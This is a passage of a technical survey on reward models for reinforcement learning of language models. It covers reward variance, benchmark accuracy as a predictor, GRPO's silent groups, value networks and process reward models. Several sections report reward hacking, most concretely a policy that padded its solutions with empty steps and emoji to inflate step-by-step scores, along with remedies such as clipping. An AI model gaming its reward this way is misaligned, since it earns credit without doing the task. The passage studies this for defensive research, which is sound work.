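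Scaling each prompt's advantages by a separate factor can do more. GRPO usually divides the advantages for each prompt by their standard deviation, which RLOO doesn't do. With two replies per prompt, the higher-scoring one gets an advantage of 1 and the other gets −1, however close their scores are. This would undo the compression in the Pythia experiment, where the ranking was perfect and only the gaps were too small. But when the ranking is mostly noise, the same division turns a meaningless gap of 0.0001 into a full-sized update.

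Other remedies are meant to strengthen the signal from the start. Trainers can sample more replies per prompt, which makes the gradient estimate less noisy, or train the reward model to leave a larger margin between good and bad replies. Combining several reward models may also help, because it is less likely that all of them are flat on a given prompt than that one is. In theory, the natural policy gradient method would remove the problem, but it requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with 2.8 billion parameters, this matrix has about $8\times10^{18}$ entries.

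### Why ranking is enough for best-of-n

Best-of-$n$ sampling uses only the order of the scores, so selecting with a flat but perfectly accurate reward model gives the same reply as selecting with the true reward. Razin and colleagues prove that no other reward model can do better on average under this method. In the four-answer example, choosing the best of four samples with the flat critic raises the average true reward from 0.28 to 0.64. The critic that ranks only D correctly reaches 0.36, because it ranks A highest whenever D is missing from the sample. The flat critic is therefore better for selection, even though it is worse for policy-gradient training.

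*RewardBench 2* (2025) found a similar split in practice. Its accuracy scores strongly predicted how well a reward model worked in best-of-$n$ sampling. In reinforcement learning, an important factor was whether the reward model and the policy came from the same model family. This suggests that designers need to test a reward model together with the policy it will train.

### Reward variance in later work

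The 2025 theorem shows that low reward variance makes training slow. Conversely, *MMR1* (2025) shows that with REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, the expected improvement from an update is at least proportional to the prompt's reward variance. This improvement is in the score the policy trains on, so the result doesn't rule out reward hacking.

When a reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, its variance is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the policy's success rate. This is 0.25 for a problem the policy solves half the time and about 0.01 for one it solves 1% of the time. *Optimizing What Policies Learn From* (2026) therefore aims for a success rate of one half, since a group of replies with identical rewards provides no contrast to learn from. But it calls reward variance only an "indirect proxy" for the quality of the training signal.

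Combining scores can also reduce the variance. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) used a language model to grade replies in several categories, such as following instructions and awareness of context. The variance within a prompt was 0.10 for the combined score and up to 0.20 for single categories. Averaging lowers the variance whenever the scores don't rise and fall together; with two independent scores of equal variance, it halves the variance. The measurement used a policy that wasn't being trained, so it doesn't show how much the lower variance would slow learning.

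*p1* (2026) found a related pattern when training a policy to write system prompts, the standing instructions a language model receives before a user's question. Across ten competition mathematics problems, the training reward improved more on those where rewards varied more between system prompts. Training on a single problem with enough variance produced an improvement, but training on the full set of problems did not.

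Learning speed depends on which outputs the reward model separates, as well as on the overall size of the gaps between their scores. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that a policy can shift probability toward mediocre outputs and stall there for arbitrarily long. A reward model that scores these outputs too low can therefore speed up learning.

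## Which measures of a reward model predict the trained policy, 2024 to 2026

The most direct way to judge a reward model is to train a policy on it and examine the policy's outputs. This is expensive, and *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that the result is also noisy because it depends on the training algorithm, the policy's architecture, the amount of compute and other settings. Designers therefore want a cheaper test that predicts the outcome before training starts.

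The usual test of a reward model is its ranking accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons. *RewardBench* (2024) uses pairs in which one answer is better for a subtle but checkable reason, such as a bug in a program or a false statement. Razin and colleagues' theorems on reward variance imply that accuracy alone can't be sufficient, but they don't show how well accuracy predicts how a trained policy performs in practice. To measure that, researchers have to train policies on many reward models and compare the results.

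When people supply the labels, some of a reward model's apparent errors may be errors in the labels. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined an open reward model trained on a dataset of 160,800 pairs of replies. The model's ranking matched the human choice in only 74% of those pairs. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the same pairs separately. Its labels matched the human choice on 86% of the pairs where the reward model had matched it both before and after training on this dataset, but on only 34% of the pairs where the reward model had differed from it both times. The two models could share a bias, but many of the disputed labels are also likely to be doubtful.

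### The accuracy paradox

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that moderately accurate reward models produced better policies than the most accurate ones. They used PPO to train T5 language models of three sizes to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions, with separate reward models scoring relevance, factuality and completeness. By varying how long each reward model trained, they got accuracies from 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. Moderate accuracy led to the best policies on all three tasks. Chen and colleagues suggest that the most accurate reward models had overfitted.

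The evidence for this paradox is weak. The three additional reward models that graded the trained policies had accuracies of 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%, within about a percentage point of the best reward models under test. A grader that misclassifies three in ten relevance examples may not reliably identify the better of two similar policies. The study also used only one dataset and one reward-model architecture, and it does not report a correlation between reward-model accuracy and policy quality.

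Chen and colleagues also suggest that the more successful reward models produced better policies because their rewards varied more, which encouraged the policy to explore. Their measurements for the smallest policy support this on two of the three tasks. On the third, factuality, the rewards from the reward model that produced the best policy varied less than those from the most accurate reward model.

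### Ten reward models and ninety comparisons

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) used the gold-model design to measure the relationship more precisely. They fine-tuned ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, randomly flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They then used each reward model as the gold model for the other nine, giving 90 gold-proxy pairs.

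For each pair, they measured how much of the possible improvement the policy achieved. Let $J$ be the average gold score, $\pi_0$ the starting policy, $\pi$ the policy optimised against the proxy and $\pi^*$ the policy optimised against the gold model with the same settings. The measure is

$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_0)}.$$

If optimising against the gold model raises the gold score from 0 to 2, and optimising against the proxy raises it only to 1.5, the policy optimised against the proxy achieves 0.75 of the possible gain.

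Accuracy on RewardBench had a Spearman correlation with the share of the gain achieved of 0.75 for best-of-$n$ sampling and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly. Accuracy should predict best-of-$n$ better because best-of-$n$ depends only on how the reward model ranks responses. Wen and colleagues add that best-of-$n$ changes the policy less and is more stable.

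This design favours accuracy as a predictor. The ten reward models shared a base model and training data, and the researchers varied the amount of random label error. Reward models from different developers also differ in their systematic preferences, such as for long answers, which a single accuracy figure can hide. The 90 pairs come from only ten reward models, so they are far from independent.

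Even here, reward models with similar accuracy led to very different gains. This wouldn't happen if every proxy score were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. Let $f$ be the true reward's share of the proxy's variance. Then

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac12+\frac1\pi\arcsin\sqrt f,$$

so an accuracy of 75% would always mean $f=0.5$, and 85% would mean about 0.79. The best-of-$n$ results included outliers from this curve. With one gold model, the gold score hardly fell as optimisation continued, while with another it fell for nearly every proxy, even at similar accuracies. Independent normal noise can't cause such a fall.

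Wen and colleagues also looked for better test sets:

- **Quality of the answers.** For PPO, the most predictive pairs set a high-ranking answer against a middling one. For best-of-$n$, they set a middling answer against a poor one. PPO moves the policy further, so errors among very good answers matter more.
- **Source of the answers.** Testing on the policy's own replies raised the correlation for PPO from 0.61 to 0.65 but lowered it for best-of-$n$ from 0.75 to 0.64.
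- **Number of answers.** Accuracy on five answers per prompt had a correlation of 0.67 with the PPO results, compared with 0.64 for two answers. With the same number of human comparisons, however, the extra answers brought no significant advantage for PPO.
- **Prompts.** The correlation for PPO weakened steadily as the researchers rewrote more of the test prompts. Accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of only 0.15 with PPO's results on the same kind of prompt.

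### Newer tests

*RewardBench 2* uses new prompts from people, whereas most earlier benchmarks reuse prompts from tests of finished policies. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original benchmark, which leaves more room to tell good ones apart. Its scores are a strong guide to best-of-$n$ performance but a less complete guide to performance after reinforcement learning.

Another approach is to check a critic's reasoning as well as its answer. *R-Align* (2026) studies generative reward models, which write out a rationale before choosing an answer. On the HelpSteer3 benchmark, accuracy correlated at 0.37 with the quality of the trained policies, while a score that also checks the rationale correlated at 0.95. Accuracy was also the weaker predictor on RewardBench 2 and on the human-preference part of Preference Proxy Evaluations. But the critics' accuracies on HelpSteer3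 all lay between 73% and 76%, a range too narrow for accuracy to predict much, so the low correlation there doesn't conflict with the higher ones that Wen and colleagues found across reward models with deliberately different amounts of label error.

Averages can also hide the weaknesses that a policy learns to exploit. The survey *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites evidence that pessimistic evaluations predict the trained policy better than average performance does, and suggests leaderboards designed to expose a reward model's shortcomings. A reward model that scores 95% on nine topics and 50% on the tenth has a higher average than one that scores 88% on all ten, but a policy could learn to exploit its failures on the tenth topic.

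*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares its accuracy scores with the results of best-of-$n$ and PPO for one small policy, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters. Using the same policy makes it easier to attribute differences in the results to the reward models, but their ranking may not hold for another policy.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Accuracy counts every wrongly ordered pair equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, by Shang, Strauss and colleagues, instead classifies errors by their effect on policy-gradient training. Its theory covers a single prompt, exact gradients and a linear softmax policy, in which each answer's logit is a linear function of the policy's parameters. In the simplest case, each logit is a separate parameter and changes at a rate equal to the answer's probability times its advantage under the proxy reward, as in the first section's gradient.

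An error in the proxy reward is benign if it hardly affects training. One kind is a wrong score for an answer whose proxy reward is below the starting average. With exact gradients, the average proxy reward never falls during training, so these answers stay below average and their logits keep falling. If the starting average is 0.5, it makes little difference whether a bad answer scores 0.1 or 0.3. But scoring the best answer below the average is not benign, because training would then steer the policy away from it.

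Errors on answers that the policy is very unlikely to give are also benign. Shang and colleagues compare a policy trained on the true reward with one trained on a proxy that is wrong only on a set of answers $\mathcal Z$. Let $\Delta$ be the largest error on that set. If each answer has its own logit, the two policies' probabilities for any group of answers differ by at most $\epsilon$ up to time $T$, as long as

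$$p_0(\mathcal Z)\le\frac{2\epsilon}{\Delta\,e^{10T}},$$

where $p_0(\mathcal Z)$ is the starting probability of giving a misjudged answer. With $\Delta=1$, $\epsilon=0.01$ and $T=1$, this requires a probability below about one in a million. With $T=2$, it requires about four in a hundred billion. The guarantee therefore weakens rapidly as training continues, and it doesn't rule out reward hacking that appears late.

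The most familiar harmful error in a reward model is scoring a bad answer above the best one, which can cause reward hacking. Scoring a bad answer below the best one but above the policy's average can also do harm. If the policy is much more likely to give the bad answer than the best one, training first moves the policy towards the bad answer and may stall there.

The same mechanism makes some errors beneficial. A mediocre answer can delay training even when its score is correct, so scoring it too low can help the policy reach the best answer sooner.

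### A likely mediocre answer

Suppose a policy has three possible answers to a prompt. It gives a bad answer with true reward 0 89% of the time, a mediocre answer with reward 0.6 10% of the time, and a good answer with reward 1 the remaining 1% of the time. Its average true reward is $0.10\times0.6+0.01\times1=0.07$. The table shows how fast each answer's logit changes at the start of training, both with the true reward and with a proxy that wrongly scores the mediocre answer 0.

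| Answer | Probability | True reward | Rate with true reward | Rate with mediocre answer scored 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0.89 | 0 | −0.0623 | −0.0089 |
| Mediocre | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.0530 | −0.0010 |
| Best | 0.01 | 1 | 0.0093 | 0.0099 |

With the true reward, the mediocre answer's logit grows 5.7 times as fast as the best answer's, because the policy gives the mediocre answer ten times as often. This outweighs the best answer's larger advantage, 0.93 against 0.53. When the mediocre answer scores 0, only the best answer's logit grows.

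In a numerical solution of the equations with the true reward, the probability of the best answer first rises to about 2%, because the bad answer loses probability to both of the others. It then falls to about 0.8% while the mediocre answer reaches 98%. The best answer passes 50% only after about 370 units of time, where time is the number of updates multiplied by the step size. With the mediocre answer scored 0, this takes about 62 units.

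The error helps only if training lasts long enough. After 40 units of time, the policy trained on the true reward has an average true reward of 0.58, while the one trained on the wrong score has about 0.12. A designer limited to a short run would do better to train on the true reward.

Initial reward variance doesn't indicate this trap. The true reward's variance starts at 0.041, about four times the faulty proxy's 0.010. The slowdown comes later, when nearly all the probability is on the mediocre answer and the true reward's variance has fallen to about 0.006. Shang and colleagues make the same observation about their theorem.

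That theorem bounds how long the policy takes to get close to the best answer's reward. If the best answer starts with probability $p$, the time is at least proportional to $p^{-14/13}$ with the true reward. Scoring the mediocre answer as low as the bad ones makes the time at most proportional to $p^{-1}$. The gap between the two times grows without limit as $p$ shrinks. The ratio of the two bounds grows much more slowly, as $p^{-1/13}$, so making the best answer a million times rarer multiplies the ratio by only about 2.9.

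The theorem also assumes that the bad answers together start with at most 10% of the probability, so the policy must already favour the mediocre answer. The example above falls outside the theorem because it starts with 89% on the bad answer, but the mechanism is the same. In their simulations, Shang and colleagues gave the mediocre answer a starting probability of 50% and the best answer 5%, 10% or 15%. The delay was longer when the best answer started with a lower probability. Mediocre answers also slowed training when gradients were sampled.

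In a real language model, answers share parameters, which can strengthen or weaken the trap. Suppose the best answer to a coding question is a working program with tests, and the mediocre answer is the same program without tests. Raising the probability of one may also raise the other's, so rewarding the mediocre answer can help. Shang and colleagues show that when the two answers are extremely similar, some reward for the mediocre one may even be necessary. When the two answers require opposite changes to the parameters, the delay gets longer and the policy may never reach the best answer.

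### Harm-aware accuracy

Designers usually don't know the true reward, so they can't classify every error in this way. They can, however, check whether a wrongly overrated answer still scores below the policy's average. Let $r$ be the proxy reward and $\bar r(x)$ the policy's average proxy reward on prompt $x$. Harm-aware accuracy counts a pair with preferred answer $y^+$ and rejected answer $y^-$ as correct if

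$$r(x,y^-)<\max\{r(x,y^+),\;\bar r(x)\}.$$

Suppose the policy's average score is 0.5 and the reward model gives the preferred answer 0.2 and the rejected one 0.3. Ordinary accuracy counts this as an error, but harm-aware accuracy doesn't, because training should make both answers less likely. Harm-aware accuracy is too lenient when the preferred answer is the best one available. It also requires sampling from the policy, and Shang and colleagues used ten replies per prompt to estimate the average.

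They tested the measure by training four language models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families with 13 reward models each, running each combination three times. They used RLOO, with ArmoRM again as the gold model. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each measure and the gain in true reward, calculated from the published results for each reward model. The last two columns show how much of the best available gain a designer would lose by choosing the reward model with the highest score on each measure.

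| Policy | Accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | Loss, choosing by accuracy | Loss, choosing by harm-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 | −0.24 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11 | 0.40 | −0.40 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.18 | −0.89 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 3% | 3% |

Harm-aware accuracy clearly helped with the two Llama models, but made little difference for OLMo and none for Qwen. For Qwen, it was almost identical to ordinary accuracy for every reward model, which means few of the wrongly ordered pairs can have had a rejected answer below the policy's average. Shang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to answers the policy is likely to produce, but this didn't help consistently.

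These correlations are much lower than the 0.61 that Wen and colleagues found for PPO, probably in large part because the 13 reward models came from several developers. Their accuracies on the training prompts also ranged only from 78% to 86%, and many of the gains were nearly equal. For the larger Llama model, seven of the 13 gains lay between 0.268 and 0.281, while gains varied by up to about 0.01 between runs.

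The choice of prompts also mattered. The first two columns of correlations use prompts from the policy's own training set. RewardBench 2 uses different prompts, and accuracy on it predicted the gains less well for all four policies. For OLMo, the reward models that did worst on RewardBench 2 tended to produce the largest gains. The weaker prediction with different prompts agrees with Wen and colleagues' finding that rewriting prompts weakens the correlation for PPO.

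The same reward model can improve one policy and harm another. One reward model, internlm2-1_8b-reward, was 82.8% accurate on the training prompts. It gave OLMo its largest gain in true reward, 0.281, but lowered the smaller Llama model's true reward by 1.945. A GPT-4 judge preferred OLMo's replies after training to those from before training 63% of the time, but preferred the Llama model's new replies only 0.9% of the time. Harm-aware accuracy was about 85% in both cases, so it could not have predicted the difference, and neither could any other measure that ignores the policy.

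The choice of grader also affects which reward model appears best. For the larger Llama model, with GPT-4 as the judge, the most accurate reward model (86.4%) led to the lowest win rate (64.6%), and the least accurate (77.8%) led to the highest (76.9%). ArmoRM gave its highest score to the policy trained with a third reward model. Shang and colleagues conclude that reliable evaluation remains an open problem. They suspect that rankings carry too little information about the true reward, and that benchmarks don't cover enough of the relevant prompts and answers.

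### Partial credit in rule-based rewards

The trap can also occur when a program computes the reward. Suppose a reply must start with a verb and obey a second formatting rule. The program can give 0.5 for each rule the reply meets, or 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise. With partial credit, the mediocre answer is a reply that meets only the easier rule.

Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on prompts with two such requirements. When the model initially met one requirement much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one. With the all-or-nothing reward, the model could learn both, but in the setting they highlight it learned both in only about half of the runs and neither in the rest. When the model initially met both requirements about equally often, both rewards tended to work well. Experiments with Llama and OLMo models gave similar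 results.

An all-or-nothing reward works only if the policy sometimes produces a fully correct reply. The researchers sampled 96 replies per prompt for Qwen, which gives a 62% chance of at least one success if the success rate is 1%, but only a 1% chance if the rate is one in 10,000. In some cases, the policy learned both requirements quickly with partial credit while the all-or-nothing reward failed, often because the model almost never met both at the start. For such cases, the researchers cite work in which starting with partial credit and later switching to the all-or-nothing reward worked better than using the all-or-nothing reward throughout.

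## Silent checks and step-by-step critics in reasoning training, 2024 to 2026

A trainer doesn't need a learned critic when a program can check the answer. In mathematics, the program compares the final answer with the known solution, and in coding, it runs the policy's code against a set of tests. It returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that learned much of its mathematical and programming skill from such checks. *COPO* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) describes a surge of interest in rule-based rewards after the release.

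### DeepSeek's reasons

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives three reasons for not using learned reward models for reasoning tasks, whether they score whole answers or single steps. DeepSeek observed that policies tend to hack such models during large-scale training. Retraining a reward model as the policy changes also takes substantial computation and complicates training.

R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1, trained on only two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between the required tags. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This is strong evidence that checks alone can be enough, though it doesn't show how a learned reward model would have done in the same run.

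DeepSeek still used reward models for qualities that no program can check, such as helpfulness. It trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of replies. Its own language model had judged each pair four times, with the two replies in random order. The preferred and rejected replies had similar lengths, so the reward model couldn't learn to favour long ones. DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's last stage of reinforcement learning, because it had found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

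### Scoring each answer against its group

R1 learned through GRPO, which a DeepSeek team had introduced in 2024 as a cheaper alternative to PPO. PPO needs a value network to estimate the average reward, and this network can be as large as the policy. GRPO instead samples a group of $G$ answers to the same question and compares each reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

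DeepSeek sampled 16 answers per question. In a smaller group of eight with two correct answers, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is 2.65. GRPO therefore reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one. It applies each answer's advantage to every token in that answer.

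If all the answers in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the question teaches the policy nothing. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) The check has worked correctly, but the group is silent. The theorems on reward variance describe the same problem, here for a critic that never makes a mistake. If the policy solves a question with probability $p$, a group of $G$ independent answers is silent with probability

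$$p^G+(1-p)^G.$$

| Success rate $p$ | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 0.05 | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.003% | under 0.001% |
| 0.9 | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |

Larger groups help, but they take proportionally more compute to sample, and even 64 answers are often too few for a question that the policy solves once in a hundred attempts.

### How often groups are silent

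In *EP-GRPO*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the logs of a GRPO run on MATH, a dataset of competition problems, with groups of eight answers per problem. In 9,922 of 16,882 training steps (58.77%), the rewards were identical and so gave the policy no training signal. If every problem were equally hard, this rate would require a success rate of about 94% or 6%. The share of steps without a signal rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late in it.

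*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports lower rates, from 28% to 45%, in six Qwen models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers chose training problems of intermediate difficulty, which should keep the rate down. For one 1.5-billion-parameter model, 24.8% of groups were entirely wrong and 15.2% entirely correct.

Across 245 of their training runs, the share of silent groups in the first 100 steps had a correlation of −0.79 with final accuracy. This share is a useful early warning, but the correlation doesn't prove that silence caused the low accuracy. The runs differed in model size and problem difficulty, and a weak model on hard problems would have many silent groups and low final accuracy even if silence had no effect.

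The problem also occurs outside mathematics. In *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator*, Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained agents to operate phone apps. The share of advantages within 0.01 of zero rose from 0.14 at the start of training to 0.48 later. They explain that the policy becomes more predictable as it trains, so it often makes the same choice in every attempt.

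### Discarding silent groups or shifting the baseline

DAPO, a training system that ByteDance and Tsinghua University released in 2025, discards silent groups and samples more questions until the batch contains only mixed groups. In DAPO's own tests, adding this filter raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 42% to 50%. But generating the discarded answers still uses compute. Han and colleagues object that the filter wastes most of a small model's samples, because such a model often gets every answer in a group wrong. The policy also learns nothing from the questions it always fails, since the filter discards those groups.

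Other methods keep the silent groups and change the average that GRPO compares their answers with. One method, by He and colleagues, adds made-up rewards that count toward the mean and standard deviation but belong to no actual answer. Adding a reward of 0.1 to eight zeros gives every wrong answer an advantage of −0.35, and adding a reward of 0.5 to eight ones gives every correct answer +0.35. Hu and colleagues add two fixed rewards, 0 and 1, to each group. Han and colleagues compare the average reward on a question with the average over the whole batch, and give this comparison more weight when the answers to the question agree.

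All three methods restore a gradient, but they give every answer in a silent group the same advantage, so an answer with one slip in the last line is treated the same as nonsense. When all eight answers are wrong, the update makes each of them less likely and moves the probability to answers the policy didn't sample, whether right or wrong. Partial credit can separate a near miss from nonsense if the designer can write rules for it. *SEVA* (Yuan, Nian and colleagues, 2026) did this for a fact-checking model by scoring five parts of its output.

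The table gives He and colleagues' results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model. GSM8K is a set of easier, school-level problems.

| Training method | MATH accuracy | GSM8K accuracy | Sampling cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 60.8% | 86.3% | – |
| GRPO | 65.0% | 65.3% | 1.0 |
| GRPO, silent groups dropped | 67.1% | 66.2% | 1.0 |
| DAPO | 68.3% | 65.8% | 1.8 |
| GRPO with invented rewards | 74.1% | 69.7% | 1.0 |

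Invented rewards look clearly best on MATH. But all four training methods made the model much worse at GSM8K, and five of the six models trained with invented rewards ended below their starting GSM8K score. Part of the benefit of invented rewards may therefore come from repairing an unusually harmful training set-up.

### When a tiny spread is noise

With a check that returns 0 or 1, dividing by the standard deviation is fairly safe, because a mixed group of eight always has a standard deviation of at least 0.33. Scores from a learned critic have no such minimum, so the division can magnify their random errors, as it can with a flat reward model. He and colleagues show that the squared advantages in a group add up to

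$$\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i^2=\frac{G\,\sigma^2}{(\sigma+\epsilon)^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards and $\epsilon$ is the tiny constant in the denominator. Suppose eight answers are equally good, but a reward model scores four of them 0.500 and the other four 0.501. The standard deviation is 0.0005, and with $\epsilon=10^{-6}$ the sum is 7.97 out of a possible 8, almost the same as if half the answers were right and half wrong.

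The difference between a check and a learned critic matters most when the policy already answers a question correctly every time. The check then gives every answer the same reward, so updates from that question stop. A learned critic's scores still differ slightly, so the updates continue and reinforce whatever the critic happens to score higher.

### Value networks that barely rank steps

Even in a mixed group, a single advantage for a whole answer is crude because it treats correct and incorrect steps alike. Yu and colleagues split a trained policy's solutions to 500 MATH problems into steps and had a language model judge each step without seeing whether the final answer was right. In wrong solutions, 51.5% of the steps were correct, yet GRPO would make them less likely. In correct solutions, 6.6% of the steps were wrong, and GRPO would reinforce them.

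PPO's value network could in principle give each step its own credit, because a step that raises the predicted reward gets a positive advantage. In *VinePPO* (2024), Kazemnejad and colleagues tested how well such networks compare alternative next steps in mathematics problems and found them barely better than chance.

VinePPO replaces the value network with sampling. At the end of each step, it generates several continuations and uses the share that reach the right answer as the value. If three of nine continuations succeed before a step and six of nine succeed after it, the step's advantage is 0.33. The estimate is unbiased, but so few samples make it noisy, and its standard error here is about 0.22. VinePPO did better than PPO on MATH and GSM8K and needed fewer updates.

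Because these values come from the same check, they provide no training signal when the policy never succeeds. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) asked a small Qwen model to find a path in a graph with ten branches of ten nodes each. The model never found one, so all the estimated values and the differences between them were zero. Neither VinePPO nor ordinary group-based training improved the model.

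Prakash and Buvanesh also estimated each step's value from the continuations of stronger models, which could solve 65% and 85% of these graphs. About half of the steps then had a non-zero advantage, but the policy still never solved the task, and its output often degenerated into repeated characters. They suspect that steps useful to the stronger models were not useful to the policy. Adding graphs with five branches of five nodes to the training data worked without any change to the algorithm, because the policy could sometimes solve those graphs and what it learned carried over to the original task. Adding graphs with only two branches, or with paths of only two nodes, didn't help.

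Two papers from 2025 suggest that PPO's value networks failed partly because of how trainers set them up. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* identifies two faults. Trainers often start the value network from a reward model, which has learned to score finished answers and gives misleading values to unfinished ones. PPO also commonly shrinks the influence of later rewards by a factor such as 0.95 per token. A reward that arrives 100 tokens later then has a direct weight of 0.006, and reasoning models write answers thousands of tokens long. The paper proposes training the value network on a fixed policy's answers before the policy starts learning, and removing the shrinkage from the network's training targets.

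*VAPO* combined these repairs with several others and reached 60% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 50% for DAPO from the same 32-billion-parameter model. Without the preliminary training of the value network, it reached only 11%. So value networks can be useful for long reasoning, but they are sensitive to how they are initialized.

### Process reward models and padded solutions

A process reward model scores each step of a solution. Like a value network, it gives feedback where a check gives none, but its scores are themselves rewards, so a policy can increase its reward directly by exploiting errors in them.

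Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a step-by-step critic without human labels. For each step in a sample solution, a language model wrote eight continuations, and the step counted as correct if any of them reached the right answer. One flaw in this rule is that a sentence such as "Let us continue" counts as a correct step because it doesn't prevent a later success.

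They then trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters using PPO, adding the step scores to the reward from the answer check. A correct final answer earned 5 points and each step up to 1, so six empty steps scoring 0.9 each earned more than a correct answer. The policy learned to write many short steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98. Later steps were single words or emoji that scored only 0.1 or 0.2 each, but they still added to the total, which reached 146 for one solution.

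The table shows accuracy on MATH when the model always picks the most likely token (greedy) and when it samples at random.

| Reward | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| Answer check only | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| Check + reward model for whole answers | 30.57% | 27.12% |
| Check + raw step scores, after 1 epoch | 11.16% | 14.68% |
| Check + normalised step scores, after 2 epochs | 29.66% | 27.14% |
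| Check + normalised step scores, after 5 epochs | 12.36% | 12.84% |
| Check + clipped step scores | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| Check + differences between step scores | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| Check + clipping and differences | 31.44% | 28.20% |

The reward model for whole answers made no difference. Gao and colleagues suggest this is because it only estimates what the check already measures exactly. Normalising the step scores delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

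Clipping replaces each step score $r_k$ with

$$\min(r_k-\eta,\;0),$$

where $\eta$ is a threshold. With $\eta=0.9$, a step that scores 0.98 earns nothing and one that scores 0.2 loses 0.7. Extra steps can then never add to the total, though they can reduce it, so the policy gains nothing by padding.

The other remedy gives each step a reward equal to its score minus the next step's score. The step before last keeps its full score, and the last step gets no reward because the answer check covers it. For four steps that score 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.7, the rewards are 0.1, −0.15, 0.95 and 0. They add up to 0.9, the score of the first step, as they would for a solution of any length. Likewise, the rewards from any later step onwards, except the last, add up to that step's score. Training therefore still favors a bland step with a high score, but writing fifty of them brings no more reward than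 writing one.

With both remedies, greedy accuracy was less than a point higher than with the check alone. The combination did better than the check alone on nearly every measure for the study's six models, which had 1.5 or 7 billion parameters.

*Stop Summation* (Cheng et al., 2025) changes how the step scores combine, so that a solution's value depends on its lowest step score instead of the sum. Suppose a correct solution has three steps that score 0.9 each, and a flawed one has steps that score 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. The sum favours the flawed solution, by 3.7 to 2.7, while the minimum, which extra steps can't raise, favours the correct one, by 0.9 to 0.1.

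In experiments with three starting models, training on summed scores collapsed at the start. Training on the worst step reached about the same reasoning performance as training on automatic checks. The best result came from adding a one-tenth share of automatic checks to the step scores, which gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model an average accuracy of 53.3% over five benchmarks. Scoring a solution by its worst step can still be exploited, since a solution that consists of one harmless remark contains no bad step. Cheng et al. report that adding the automatic checks further reduced reward hacking.

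### A reward model that only breaks ties

*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao and colleagues, 2025) uses the check to determine which answers count as right and a reward model only to rank answers within each class. The reward model's scores are rescaled to fall in a narrow band around 0 for wrong answers and around 1 for right ones. If each band extends 0.1 to either side, wrong answers score between −0.1 and 0.1 and right ones between 0.9 and 1.1, so a right answer always scores at least 0.8 higher than a wrong one, however badly the reward model errs. The method also gives more weight to questions on which the reward model's scores vary more. On mathematics benchmarks, the method did better than either the check or the reward model alone.

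The guarantee depends on the check being correct. A program whose reference answer is 1/2 may reject 0.5, and the reward model then can't raise that answer's score above the lower band. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* reports weaknesses in both rule-based checks of mathematical answers and the learned models that trainers use instead.

The narrow bands also don't protect against the reward model's mistakes when every answer in a group is wrong, because the reward model alone then determines the ranking. If the trainer divides by the group's standard deviation, a band 0.2 wide produces updates as large as those from a mixed group. The reward model therefore has the most influence on the questions where the check can't expose its mistakes.

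A silent group wastes computation but does not push the policy in a wrong direction, whereas a learned score produces an update from every group, including those where the score is wrong. In the 1.5-billion-parameter experiment of Gao and colleagues, raw step scores lowered greedy accuracy by 19 points compared with the check alone, while the best corrected version raised it by only 0.9.

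## Judges, and critics retrained alongside the policy, 2025 to 2026

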